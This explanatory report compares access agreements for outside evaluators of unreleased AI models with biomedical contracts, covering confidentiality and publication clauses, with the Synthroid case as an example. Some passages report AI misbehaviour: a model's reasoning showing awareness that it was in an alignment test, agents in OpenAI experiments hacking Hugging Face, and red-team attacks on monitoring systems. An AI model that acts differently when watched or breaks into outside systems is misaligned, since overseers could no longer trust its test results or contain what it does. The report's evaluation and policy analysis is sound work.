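# Contract terms that govern outside researchers' access to unreleased AI models

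## How access agreements work, and why biomedicine is the comparison

Companies that build large AI models (developers) let some outside researchers and organisations (evaluators) test or review a model before the public can use it. An access agreement is the contract that governs this work. It covers the use of the model and any non-public information that comes with it, and sets out what the evaluator may ask, keep, share and publish. A closed model normally runs only on computers that the developer controls, so outsiders can test it early only if the developer consents and they accept its terms.

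Biomedical research has worked under similar contracts for decades. A scientist who wants another laboratory's mouse strain, a hospital's patient records or a drug company's experimental drug usually has to sign one. Disputes over these contracts have left a long record of which terms delay or suppress results, while the record for AI is shorter and mostly not public.

Developers have published very little of their contracts. The main exception is a set of excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). One excerpt helps explain why so little is public, because it lists "the terms and conditions of this Agreement" as confidential information, which the evaluator may not disclose. OpenAI chose the excerpts and calls them illustrative, so we know that some contracts contain this wording but not how many. For most other terms, the only evidence is a description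 by one of the parties, and for a few it is a press report.

### Unreleased models and the people who test them

An unreleased model is any model, or version of one, that the public cannot use at the time in question. Training produces a series of snapshots, called checkpoints. The developer then trains the model further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and adds filters and monitors around it. The public eventually gets one version out of many, and some models are never released. OpenAI's contract text defines a model's status by whether it is public at the evaluator's "proposed publication date", so a model that was secret during the test would not count as unreleased if it were public by that date. The same definition includes "versions and snapshots". On that wording, a special version without safeguards would stay unreleased after the ordinary version had launched.

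The evaluators are a small group of non-profits, companies and government bodies. METR, a non-profit, measures how long a task AI systems can complete on their own and assesses the risk that they escape human control. Transluce, another non-profit, studies behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. Irregular, a company, specialises in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator, along with METR and the biosecurity group SecureBio. The UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report that the British think tank RUSI produced with Google's support. The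 institute's US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has tested models before release under voluntary agreements with developers.

Academics and individual specialists have had separate ways to get access. In December 2024, OpenAI invited safety researchers to apply for early use of its next models in a call titled *Early access for safety testing*. OpenAI also told the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* that more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, had worked with snapshots of GPT-4o for several months before its launch. But few organisations can carry out a full assessment rigorously and securely, according to the Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' industry body.

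### What an evaluator receives

Hurel and colleagues describe three levels of access. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send the model questions and read its answers. With grey-box access, the evaluator can also see some of the model's workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word, or train the model further on the evaluator's own data. White-box access covers everything, including the weights, which are the numbers that make up the trained model.

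METR's test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 sits around the middle. According to the list in METR (2026), OpenAI supplied the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, both through an API (a connection that lets one program query another). It also supplied the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers), a setup guide, and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk. The list does not include the model's weights.

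These items change what an evaluator can find. A model that refuses to explain a cyberattack may still be able to carry one out, so evaluators who measure capability want a version that answers anything, which OpenAI calls a "helpful-only" model. Written reasoning can show signs that a model is aware of being tested. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 reason to think that high scores might block its deployment. The model still answered correctly, so the answers alone looked reassuring, but in 52% of those runs its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs of awareness that this was an alignment test, against 0% in the comparison runs.

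Some evaluators also get internal documents. Early in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR their most capable internal models and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI inside the company, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). For gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI asked assessors to review its own worst-case experiments over several weeks instead of running new ones, reasoning that few outsiders have the infrastructure to repeat them. This is a reasonable division of labour, but the assessors depend on what the developer chose to run and record.

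Since 2026, a few evaluators have also had a desk in the developer's office.

### Five forms of agreement

The simplest access agreement is a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), in which the evaluator promises to keep what it learns secret. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under what it calls a standard NDA. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve METR's post because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. So an agreement about secrecy can also give the developer control over publication.

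The evaluator is a supplier under a paid services contract. One of OpenAI's excerpts refers throughout to a "Supplier" that performs "Services" and creates "Supplier Work Product". Either the supplier keeps the right to use that product for non-commercial research, or OpenAI "licenses back" the right. A licence back suggests that OpenAI owns the evaluator's work under some of these contracts. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or model credits, though some decline. It says that no payment depends on the result.

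Another OpenAI excerpt refers to a "Researcher" instead of a supplier, as a research agreement would, and also to a "Disclosing Party" and a "Receiving Party". It exempts non-commercial research from confidentiality if OpenAI has approved it in writing or if the results come from a publicly available version of a model. The different terms are the only sign that OpenAI has two forms, and it does not explain which evaluators sign which.

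Government institutes work under voluntary agreements, often memoranda of understanding, which record what both sides intend and may create few enforceable duties. The US institute signed its first such agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. They gave it access to major new models before and after release. Governments can also offer developers something in return. The Frontier Model Forum sees particular value in outside tests on classified subjects, where developers may lack the data or expertise.

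The newest form is the embedded-evaluator agreement, under which the evaluator's staff work inside the developer's offices or systems. Short visits came first. METR lists two three-week exercises in 2026 in which its staff attacked the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents; a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, joined the one at OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, August 2026) describes six days at OpenAI's premises investigating a hacking incident that involved the company's agents. In September, leading developers committed to giving outside evaluators "employee-like" access, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

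Anthropic and OpenAI have since announced arrangements. Anthropic's began in October with METR. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six visitors have company equipment and workspace, and Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, lists METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as evaluators. Apollo is sending six people for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls it essential that OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

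Transluce describes its terms in more detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff get six weeks of access, starting in early December, to a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, and to selected evaluations and transcripts. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for more access. OpenAI may also see the report early and request redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models. Transluce takes no payment and will disclose which requests OpenAI declined. It says its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) likewise found the programme much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said he would grant.

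### The clauses that recur

The same six subjects recur in access agreements, whatever their form. A confidentiality clause defines what the evaluator may not disclose. A publication clause gives the developer some power over the manuscript. A review right lets the developer read it and comment, a redaction right lets it have specified content removed, and an approval right lets it forbid publication. OpenAI had an approval right over METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. In METR's four-company pilot, the developers had no approval right over the public report but received a courtesy draft a week ahead.

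Scope clauses specify the versions, tools, people and dates covered. Liability clauses determine who bears losses, sometimes through an indemnity, which is one party's promise to pay claims that fall on the other. Reuse clauses govern what each side may later do with transcripts, test questions and results. Termination clauses cover how access ends and what the evaluator must return or destroy, and a survival clause keeps certain duties, typically secrecy, in force afterwards.

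Hurel and colleagues propose contract terms on several of these subjects: data destruction, expiry dates, prompt notice of security breaches, and a ban on logging outputs for "distillation", which means training a copy of a model on the original's answers. They also propose a safe harbour, a promise that shields good-faith research from legal action. These recommendations come from workshops and consultations with 39 experts and do not show what signed contracts contain. There is hardly any evidence about liability terms in signed contracts. OpenAI's excerpts contain no indemnity, and Transluce's account of its terms does not mention one.

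### Three biomedical contracts

A material transfer agreement (MTA) is a contract under which one laboratory gives another a research material. For example, if a university has bred mice that lack a gene involved in diabetes and a second university wants some, the second signs an MTA, typically promising to use the mice only for research and not to pass them on. In 1995 the US National Institutes of Health published a standard MTA for non-profit institutions, the Uniform Biological Material Transfer Agreement (UBMTA), so that they wouldn't have to negotiate each transfer from scratch. An institution signs the master text once, and then needs only a short letter naming the material for each transfer to another signatory.

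A data use agreement (DUA) sets what a recipient may do with data, usually about people. For example, researchers who want access to MIMIC, a research database of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital, must agree not to try to identify patients and not to share their access with anyone else.

A clinical-trial agreement is a contract between the sponsor of a drug or device trial and the institution that runs it. For instance, a company with a new blood-pressure drug pays a teaching hospital to give the drug to patients under a written protocol. The agreement covers who pays if the drug injures a patient, who owns the data, and how long the company may review a manuscript before the hospital's doctors submit it to a journal.

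### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

For terms on publishing, the clinical-trial agreement is a better comparison for AI access than the MTA. An evaluator of an AI model, like a researcher running a drug trial, studies the provider's own product, and a bad result can delay a launch or embarrass the company. Under an MTA, an outsider also borrows something that only the owner can supply, but it is usually a research tool. The university that sends out diabetic mice may want credit or a share in later inventions, though it rarely loses anything because of how the recipient's experiment turns out.

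The comparison with biomedicine fits some AI tests better than others. In many company-sponsored trials, the sponsor writes the protocol and the hospital carries it out, whereas OpenAI describes its independent evaluations as open-ended work in which outside teams apply their own methods. Such evaluations are closest to investigator-initiated trials, in which a doctor designs the study and the company supplies the drug. Drug sponsors also need trials, because regulators will not approve a new drug without them. AI developers have mostly invited outside tests voluntarily, so an evaluator that refuses bad terms usually does little to delay a model's release.

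Another difference is that a laboratory that cannot get a mouse strain on decent terms can sometimes breed its own or order a similar one from a repository, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol is available only from its developer before launch. This weakens the evaluator's negotiating position and makes the results hard to check, since a second team cannot obtain the same version unless the developer agrees. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that replication may require a near-identical model and full documentation, and that these are often difficult to achieve.

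The two fields also work on different timescales. Clinical trials commonly last years, so a sponsor's month or two to review the manuscript adds comparatively little delay. The visits to OpenAI and Anthropic described above lasted from six days to four months. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) reports that, until recently, outside tests often took place on the final checkpoint shortly before release. A review period copied from a trial contract could easily last longer than the test itself and end after the launch that the test was meant to inform.

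A researcher who receives mice can normally publish their blood-sugar readings, but OpenAI's contract text treats the outputs of unreleased models as confidential information. METR (2026) says that, to protect such information, it lets only the researchers on a given evaluation generate or see the model's answers. Developers have real reasons for these restrictions. Hurel and colleagues rate even plain querying a medium risk for model theft, because of distillation, and answers from a version without safeguards may contain usable instructions for an attack. Evaluators can also be hacked. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its API keys, though the key was for public models and METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. A data use agreement (DUA) is only a partial guide here, because it exists chiefly to protect patients, who are third parties to the contract,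 while the secrecy in an access agreement mainly protects the developer, whose model is being examined.

Finally, evaluators depend on companies for future access. METR is unusually frank that its work requires good relations with them. In its four-company pilot, this led it to let any company withdraw without public notice and to set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. In some cases it also held back an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, and the claims it describes dropping do sound marginal. Transluce will face similar pressure. It and OpenAI intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027, with the details still open, so Transluce may well be negotiating that assessment while writing up their pilot. Hospitals that depend on sponsored trials face the same problem, but they can look for another sponsor, while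 an evaluator of the most capable models has only a handful of companies to choose from.

No single biomedical contract therefore serves as the template, and the best guide changes from clause to clause.

| Clause | Closest biomedical guide | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Clinical-trial agreement for the developer's plans and methods; DUA for transcripts and internal records | A sponsor has trade secrets in an unfinished product; a data recipient holds files that could do harm if they leaked |
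| Publication | Clinical-trial agreement | The provider gains or loses by the result |
| Scope | DUA | It typically ties access to named users and a stated purpose |
| Liability | Clinical-trial agreement, with the MTA as a contrast | Sponsors usually cover injuries from their product; recipients of materials usually carry their own risk |
| Reuse | MTA | Laboratories have long argued over copies, modified versions and reach-through rights, which are a provider's claims on what the recipient later discovers or makes |
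| Termination | MTA or DUA | Both commonly require the recipient to return or destroy what it holds |

The last row applies when the work ends in an orderly way. If a developer cuts off a test halfway, the better precedent is a sponsor that halts a trial early, because in both cases whoever stops the work may have seen where the results were heading.

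## What counts as the developer's confidential information

An access agreement usually defines confidential information in one clause and covers publication in another, but the definition often has more effect on what an evaluator can publish. Suppose the publication clause gives the developer only 30 days to review a manuscript, after which the evaluator may publish even if the developer objects. If the same contract counts every test result as confidential information, the evaluator still can't publish anything worthwhile after the 30 days, because the duty of secrecy covers all the results.

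The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 are the best evidence of what a developer treats as confidential. The "Supplier" and "Researcher" wordings differ enough that a researcher could be free to publish a finding under one but not the other.

### What a supplier must keep secret

The supplier's definition begins with any information about OpenAI's business, technology or research that OpenAI discloses, or that the supplier "has or obtains access" to while doing the work. The information doesn't have to be marked confidential, and a remark overheard in a corridor would qualify. This breadth matters more now that some evaluators work in developers' offices. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, expect on-site evaluators to come across more sensitive information than remote ones, sometimes by accident.

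The definition then adds the "Supplier Work Product". The excerpts do not define this term, but it presumably includes the evaluator's transcripts, scores and drafts. Secrecy clauses usually protect what one side gives the other, but this one makes the evaluator's own analysis OpenAI's confidential information. By contrast, OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023), written for ordinary customers, protect what either side discloses and expressly include the customer's own content. The supplier definition ends with the terms of the agreement itself.

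Under a separate passage on research publications, confidential information also includes non-public models, their outputs, and any work product that the supplier "created or discovered" by using such a model. This covers a model's answer to a single question, its score on a thousand questions, and the bare conclusion that a safeguard failed.

The same passage lets the supplier publish non-commercial research on two conditions. The research must not disclose confidential information unless OpenAI has expressly permitted this in writing beforehand. OpenAI must also review and approve the work in writing before any publication "or disclosure", which, read literally, includes a conference talk or a draft sent to a colleague. A paper that contains no confidential information therefore still needs approval. OpenAI describes its review as a check on confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the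 excerpt does not limit it to those grounds.

The two supplier passages don't quite match, and they may come from different contracts. The confidentiality passage covers all work product, even from public models, while the publication passage specifically covers work on non-public models. The confidentiality passage also lets the supplier use the information only for its work for OpenAI. Read literally, this clause would prevent an evaluator that learned from an unreleased model how to write a better test from applying the lesson to another company's model. OpenAI seems unlikely to enforce the clause that far, but a cautious lawyer would still warn the evaluator about it.

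### The exceptions

The supplier and researcher wordings both exempt from confidentiality any information that is public through no fault of the evaluator, that the evaluator already had, or that a third party rightfully supplied. An evaluator that wants to rely on prior knowledge has to prove it already had the information, so it needs copies of its test questions and methods dated before its access began.

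Only the researcher wording has an exception for independent development. It applies when people at the evaluator who have had no access to the protected information reach the same result. For example, one team might test an unreleased model and find that a certain phrasing defeats its safeguards, while a colleague elsewhere in the organisation finds the same trick on a public model. The colleague may publish if the evaluator can document that the two worked separately. That would be difficult in a small organisation where everybody shares a chat channel.

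The researcher wording also requires approval for fewer publications. A researcher doing non-commercial work needs approval only to publish results from model versions that are not public, while a supplier needs it for every publication.

Its other concession is that secrecy ends two years after disclosure, except for a trade secret, which stays protected for as long as it remains one. The two years run separately for each piece of information, starting on the day it is disclosed rather than when the contract ends. Under the U.S. Code (2021), information is a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others do not know it and cannot readily find it out. A training method would often qualify, but it is less clear whether a test score would.

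Neither supplier passage contains a time limit or an exception for independent development. OpenAI published only parts of these contracts, so the unpublished parts may contain both.

### Two versions tested in March

Suppose an evaluator signs a contract with OpenAI's wording in February 2027 and tests two versions of a model on 10 March. Version A has the normal safeguards, and OpenAI releases it on 15 April. Version B is the same model without safeguards, and OpenAI never releases it. Version A answers 4 of 100 requests for help with cyberattacks, and version B answers 90. The table shows what the evaluator may publish.

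| Date | Supplier wording | Researcher wording |
|---|---|---|
| February 2027, before the tests | Its own earlier methods and results, but not the contract's terms | Its own earlier methods and results; the excerpt does not show whether the terms are secret |
| May 2027, version A | Results only with written approval | Results, if the research is non-commercial |
| May 2027, version B | Results only with written approval and express permission to disclose confidential information | Results only with written approval |
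| After 10 March 2029, version B | No change from May 2027 | Results, unless they are a trade secret |

February is a good time for the evaluator to publish its methods, since OpenAI cannot later claim public information as its secret. But publishing the test questions would let developers train on them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) points out that evaluators have secrets of their own, such as test sets that no developer has seen. A dated private copy would keep the questions secret while proving that the evaluator had them by that date.

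Between the tests and the release, the evaluator needs OpenAI's consent to publish either number. In May, under the researcher wording, it can publish the 4 but not the 90. A reader who sees only the 4 can't tell whether the model lacks the skill or the safeguards are blocking it, and the difference matters a great deal if someone later bypasses the safeguards.

The tested version must also be the released one. If OpenAI trains version A further between 10 March and 15 April, the snapshot that the evaluator tested was never public, and both the 4 and the 90 stay secret. The researcher wording also does not specify whether a version had to be public on the day of the test or only by the day of publication. The supplier wording uses the proposed publication date. An evaluator could avoid both problems by repeating the test on the public product in May, but would then report after the launch.

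By March 2029 the researcher's two years have ended, and only the trade-secret exception could still protect the 90. OpenAI might argue that competitors would pay to know what its models can do without safeguards. That argument is plausible in 2027 but weaker in 2029, when the model is probably obsolete (OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol in under a year) and the result is mostly of historical interest. An account of how OpenAI trained version B might well keep its value for longer. The evaluator has to judge for itself whether the exception still applies, and risks a breach-of-contract claim if a court disagrees.

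So unless the developer consents, findings about a model that never launches stay secret for at least two years under the researcher wording and with no apparent end date under the supplier wording. Such models can matter as much as released ones. The experiments that led OpenAI's agents to hack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used what OpenAI calls a "highly-persistent internal model" as well as GPT-5.6 Sol. The public can read about the internal model's role in Wijk and colleagues' report because OpenAI, which could redact any non-public information about the model, chose to leave the description in.

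### How METR keeps secrets, and what its staff cannot say

An evaluator that handles several developers' secrets needs its own rules, and these can restrict what it says more than any contract does. The policy METR described publicly in February 2026 sorts information into six levels, from public to internally siloed. It covers funding, policy work and relations with developers as well as access to models. The level appears as a prefix on documents and chat channels.

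When a developer supplies an unreleased model, METR gives the model an animal codename such as "playful-panda". Staff use the codename even when both people know which model it is, and they call its developer "the playful-panda lab". New staff practise deflecting awkward questions in mock interviews, and METR keeps a log of slips and near misses.

Several of the rules are meant to keep outsiders from inferring confidential information. Staff should not confirm that METR lacks access to a model, because if they deny access in some cases, refusing to answer in others suggests that METR has it. They should also avoid public prediction markets on subjects they may have inside knowledge about. The name of a calendar event can also reveal confidential information, since a screen outside a meeting room may display it.

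The rules on commenting about developers are the broadest. Staff must base any comment only on public information. They may point out that a company's safety framework lacks a component that METR recommends, or that METR found one company's model better than another's at autonomous tasks. Outside official communications, they should avoid sweeping statements, such as that no developer has anything close to a certain capability.

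A listener would assume that someone at METR was speaking from inside knowledge, and might be right. As a result, people unusually well placed to correct a false claim about what AI can do may have to keep quiet, even when they formed their view from public sources. The published contract excerpts do not impose this restriction, and METR's policy does not forbid criticism. Still, outsiders can't easily tell how much of an evaluator's caution protects secrets rather than its good relations with developers.

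### Secrecy about the relationship itself

In November 2024 Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, announced FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. They were new and unpublished, so no model could have been trained on them. In December, OpenAI announced that its unreleased o3 model had scored just over 25%, while earlier models had scored less than 2%. The public learned only then that OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

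Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes the terms of its agreement with OpenAI, though the contract is not public. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. It had the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still preparing as an independent check. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement. It asked before the benchmark's November launch and received permission ahead of the o3 announcement.

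Fortune (2025) reported that one of Epoch AI's contractors complained online that the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's involvement. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised and said that the contract had prevented earlier disclosure of the funding. However, Epoch AI said in its own statement that the agreement did not stop it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, and admitted that it should have done so more systematically. The contract therefore explains why the public was not told earlier, but only partly explains why the mathematicians did not know.

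This contract was for building a test, but a secrecy clause about the relationship would work the same way in an access agreement. There is no evidence here that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems, and the score may have been sound. But anyone judging a benchmark would want to know that a company whose models it tests owns the questions and has most of the answers. The contributors might also have wanted to know this before agreeing to help. OpenAI may have wanted secrecy, for example, to hide its plans for a model that was good at mathematics. Disclosing that an unnamed AI company had paid for the problems and could see them would have protected those plans almost as well. Epoch AI's page for the benchmark now discloses that OpenAI funded it and has exclusive access to part of it.

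OpenAI had a better reason for secrecy before the launch of GPT-4. Rachel Freedman, a safety researcher, has described signing an NDA that covered even the existence of an early-access programme for the model, which included perhaps five to ten researchers. Freedman's impression was that OpenAI wanted to keep GPT-4's existence secret, and naming the programme would have revealed it. OpenAI later released the participants from this obligation. Secrecy of this kind does little harm until one of the parties publishes a result that readers will take to be independent, as happened with FrontierMath.

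Similar reasoning applies to the terms of an agreement. If the terms are secret, readers of an evaluator's report can't find out whether the developer had the right to approve it. Other evaluators can't learn what their peers accepted, which weakens their position in negotiations. The developer, by contrast, can publish its terms when it likes, as OpenAI did. Prices and security arrangements may deserve protection, but a contract could list those as confidential without covering the other terms.

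OpenAI has already made exceptions, agreeing at the outset that Wijk and colleagues could describe the high-level scope and terms of their Hugging Face investigation. Charnock and colleagues suggest that detailed reports could routinely include this information and explain how the terms constrained the evaluator.

### Why developers want a broad definition

Trade-secret law partly determines what counts as confidential. A company that does not take reasonable measures to protect a secret can lose legal protection for it, and courts look for signed confidentiality agreements. The law firm Finnegan describes a Massachusetts case, *Koch Acton v. Koller*, in which the court decided that keeping information behind passwords was not enough when the company had not made employees sign such agreements.

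Time limits carry a similar risk. Gordon (2018), in *Trade Secrets and Non-Disclosure Agreements*, cites two courts that treated an NDA's expiry as a sign that the owner was no longer taking reasonable measures to protect secrecy, and two California decisions that treated it as only one fact for a jury to weigh. Garrett, Murnane and Krachie (2026), in *The Risk of Expiring NDAs to Trade Secret Status Under the DTSA*, still consider the risk very real. Gordon advises protecting trade secrets indefinitely and, where the law requires a time limit, applying it to all other information. OpenAI's wording for researchers has this structure, so its trade-secret exception looks like standard drafting rather than a device aimed at evaluators.

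Trade-secret law explains why developers insist on an NDA, but it doesn't require them to treat every output as secret. In *Beyond Trade Secrecy*, Hrdy and Seaman examined employees' confidentiality agreements that came to light in federal trade-secret lawsuits. They found that these contracts almost always reached beyond trade secrets and almost never had a time limit, so a two-year limit is generous by comparison. They argue that courts should presume such contracts unenforceable unless the employer can justify them. Their sample comes from employment disputes, so it is weak evidence about access agreements.

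Developers also worry about theft, with reason. METR (2026) classes the outputs of private models as sensitive, and information about training methods, release dates and internal incidents as highly sensitive. In May 2026, METR received a tip that hackers were targeting it, possibly to get access to frontier models. Around the same time, a bug in one of its public websites made some sensitive model output accessible to anyone who found the bug. An independent security researcher reported it, and METR found no sign that the hackers had exploited it. Even careful evaluators can make such mistakes. But the danger comes from what the evaluator stores, so a contract can require secure storage of transcripts without requiring the evaluator to get permission before reporting that the model failed a test.

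Dangerous findings are a better argument for putting secrecy ahead of publication. An evaluator may discover a reliable way around a model's safeguards, or get usable instructions for an attack from a version without safeguards. If the contract makes all outputs confidential, the developer has time to fix the problem, and the evaluator doesn't have to decide alone which details are safe to publish. But that wording also covers results that are merely embarrassing to the developer.

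A contract could limit confidential information to a short list of categories. Charnock and colleagues describe a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to let developers redact material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. This would protect dangerous instructions and trade secrets without making every output secret. "Commercially sensitive" is the weak point, because a developer could use it to redact proof that a model is unsafe, on the grounds that the proof would hurt sales. The category would be safer if the contract limited it to information that a competitor could use to build or copy a model.

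## Publication clauses in biomedical research and what they did

A publication clause can give the provider a say over the manuscript even if the contract excludes test results from its definition of confidential information. Biomedical contracts have granted rights ranging from a courtesy copy to a veto, and several teams have tried to count how often drug companies obtained them.

### Five degrees of control

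A provider's power over publication has five levels: notice, comment, delay, redaction and approval. Suppose a hospital's doctors finish a paper on 1 March, and it shows that a company's new drug damages the liver. The table shows what the company could do at each level.

| Step | The provider's power | What happens to the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | See the paper before publication | The doctors send the company a copy and submit the paper to a journal a week later |
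| Comment | Reply within a fixed time, after which the authors decide | The company has until 31 March; the doctors correct a dose and keep their conclusion |
| Delay | Postpone publication for a set period | The company takes another 60 days to file a patent, so the doctors submit on 30 May |
| Redaction | Have specified content removed | The doctors cut a passage on how the company makes the tablets |
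| Approval | Forbid publication | The company refuses, and the paper stays in a drawer |

An ordinary review right combines notice and comment, but a right can be stronger than its name suggests. If a right to comment has no deadline, a company can hold up a paper for as long as it keeps finding faults. A right to delay with no end date amounts to a right of approval, as does a right to redact anything the provider likes. Some trial contracts let the sponsor "comment" but require the researchers to comply. To place a clause on the scale, a researcher has to check its time limit and who decides when the two sides disagree.

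### What the US National Institutes of Health considers reasonable

NIH's *Uniform Biological Material Transfer Agreement* (1995), the standard contract for laboratory materials, gives the provider none of these powers. It "shall not be interpreted to prevent or delay publication of research findings", and the recipient only has to acknowledge where the material came from. NIH listed "required approval for publication", when it published the text, among the problems that had slowed or stopped the sharing of materials.

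The clause governs only how people read this one agreement, so it would not obviously override a separate NDA between the same two institutions. Signatories may also negotiate custom terms for material of unusual commercial or research value, which providers have the most reason to want to control. Addgene's *Tech Transfer News* describes a survey of the university offices that handle these contracts. More than half said that providers at least sometimes required a delay or a review before publication, and 86% thought it important to resolve such issues.

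NIH (1999) later set out which terms its grantee institutions should accept when they acquire research tools, including from companies. The draft guidelines mentioned a publication delay of 30 days. Many commenters thought this too short, and the final text describes a delay of 30 to 60 days as "generally viewed as reasonable" for filing a patent or checking a manuscript for confidential information. It describes excessive delays, editorial control, approval of publications and the withholding of data as "unacceptable" because they undermine the credibility of the results.

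On the five-step scale, NIH therefore accepts a short delay and, by implication, the removal of a provider's secrets, but not a requirement for approval. The guidelines are a condition of grants, not a regulation, though NIH reserved the right to impose them as specific requirements on an institution that made too little progress. They cover research that NIH funds, so they do not apply to drug trials funded entirely by companies, which have produced the worst disputes.

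### Betty Dong and the levothyroxine study

Levothyroxine replaces thyroid hormone in people whose bodies make too little of it. In the 1980s one brand, Synthroid, dominated the American market, helped by its manufacturer's claims that other versions were not equivalent. According to *Thyroid Storm*, Drummond Rennie's 1997 editorial in the medical journal JAMA, Synthroid's manufacturer, Flint Laboratories, approached Betty Dong in 1987 to test those claims. Dong, a pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), had recently published a letter favouring two brand-name products, including Synthroid, over generic ones, and both sides expected Synthroid to do better.

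The contract, which Dong signed in May 1988, made the study's data confidential and "not to be published or otherwise released without written consent" from Flint. University policy forbade such a clause and allowed a sponsor at most 30 days to comment, plus 60 if it wanted to apply for a patent. But the university did not yet require a central office to check such contracts, and Dong assumed that the clause was routine.

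*Letter Urging FDA to Review Safety and Efficacy of Pharmaceuticals*, which the consumer group Public Citizen sent in 1996, reports that UCSF regularly approved contracts similar to Dong's. A university lawyer read her contract after it was signed and said that it would not prevent publication and that the university would defend her if there was trouble.

In the study, each patient took four versions of the drug in random order, each for at least six weeks, and the main investigators did not know which was which. By the end of 1990, the team had found that all four were bioequivalent, meaning they delivered the hormone into the blood at a similar rate and in similar amounts. The Los Angeles Times (1997) reported the team's estimate that Americans would save $356 million a year if half of all levothyroxine prescriptions were for generic versions.

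By then Boots Pharmaceuticals owned Flint. Its representatives had visited the study about three times a year and raised only small problems. After seeing the results, Boots spent four years attacking the choice of patients, the laboratory tests, the statistics and the ethics of the work, and complained to the university's chancellor. Two university investigations found only minor, easily corrected faults. Dong's team made many changes to its drafts to accommodate the company, then decided to publish anyway.

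JAMA received the paper in April 1994, sent it to five reviewers, accepted it in November and scheduled it for 25 January 1995. On 13 January Dong withdrew it. UCSF had a new lawyer, who read the consent clause literally, and the university told the authors it would not defend them if Boots sued. The senior author said the company had twice threatened a lawsuit if publication hurt sales, which the company denied. Boots was also up for sale, so the university feared a claim for large damages. The German company BASF bought Boots in March 1995 for $1.4 billion and made it part of its subsidiary Knoll.

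The consent clause had stopped the researchers from publishing but did not restrict the company, which then published the data itself. Gilbert Mayor, who had monitored the study for Boots, was the lead author of a 16-page reanalysis that reached the opposite conclusion. It appeared in a journal where Mayor was an associate editor, and it did not acknowledge the people who had done the study.

The Wall Street Journal reported the story in April 1996. In November the Food and Drug Administration told Knoll that it had misbranded Synthroid, and noted that Knoll had Dong's results but had not disclosed them. Later that month Knoll agreed not to block the paper. JAMA printed it on 16 April 1997 with its content unchanged, alongside a letter from Knoll disputing the conclusions and a reply from the authors. Rennie conceded that one long-term measure of thyroid function was similar on average but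 varied between individuals, which might matter to a patient who switches brands.

Rennie puts the total delay at about seven years. The consent clause directly explains only about the last 27 months, after the withdrawal. For much of the time before that, Dong's team was answering objections, which could happen under any right to comment that has no deadline.

No judge ruled on the clause. UCSF could have asked a court whether it was enforceable, but the researchers feared a long case and doubted that the university would protect them. Rennie thought that Boots would probably not have sued if the university had stood behind its staff. If so, the clause was effective because of a cautious lawyer's advice.

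### How often sponsors had such rights

Rennie called the Synthroid case extreme, and probably few sponsors have fought a paper for so long, but the right that Boots relied on was common. *Constraints on Publication Rights in Industry-Initiated Clinical Trials* (Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2006) compared published trials with their protocols, the detailed plans that researchers submit to an ethics committee before they start. It covered 44 company-initiated randomised trials that committees in Copenhagen and Frederiksberg had approved in 1994–95. In 22 of them, the sponsor owned the data or had to approve the manuscript. Another 18 had other constraints on publication. In 16 trials the sponsor could see results as they accumulated, and in a further 16 it could stop the trial at any time for any reason. None of the published reports mentioned any of these terms.

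The same team found similar constraints in 41 of 44 protocols from 2004. According to Gornall in the medical journal BMJ, Denmark's drug-industry association publicly attacked the researchers and accused them of scientific misconduct. Later samples, including one from a separate group in other countries, have produced similar numbers.

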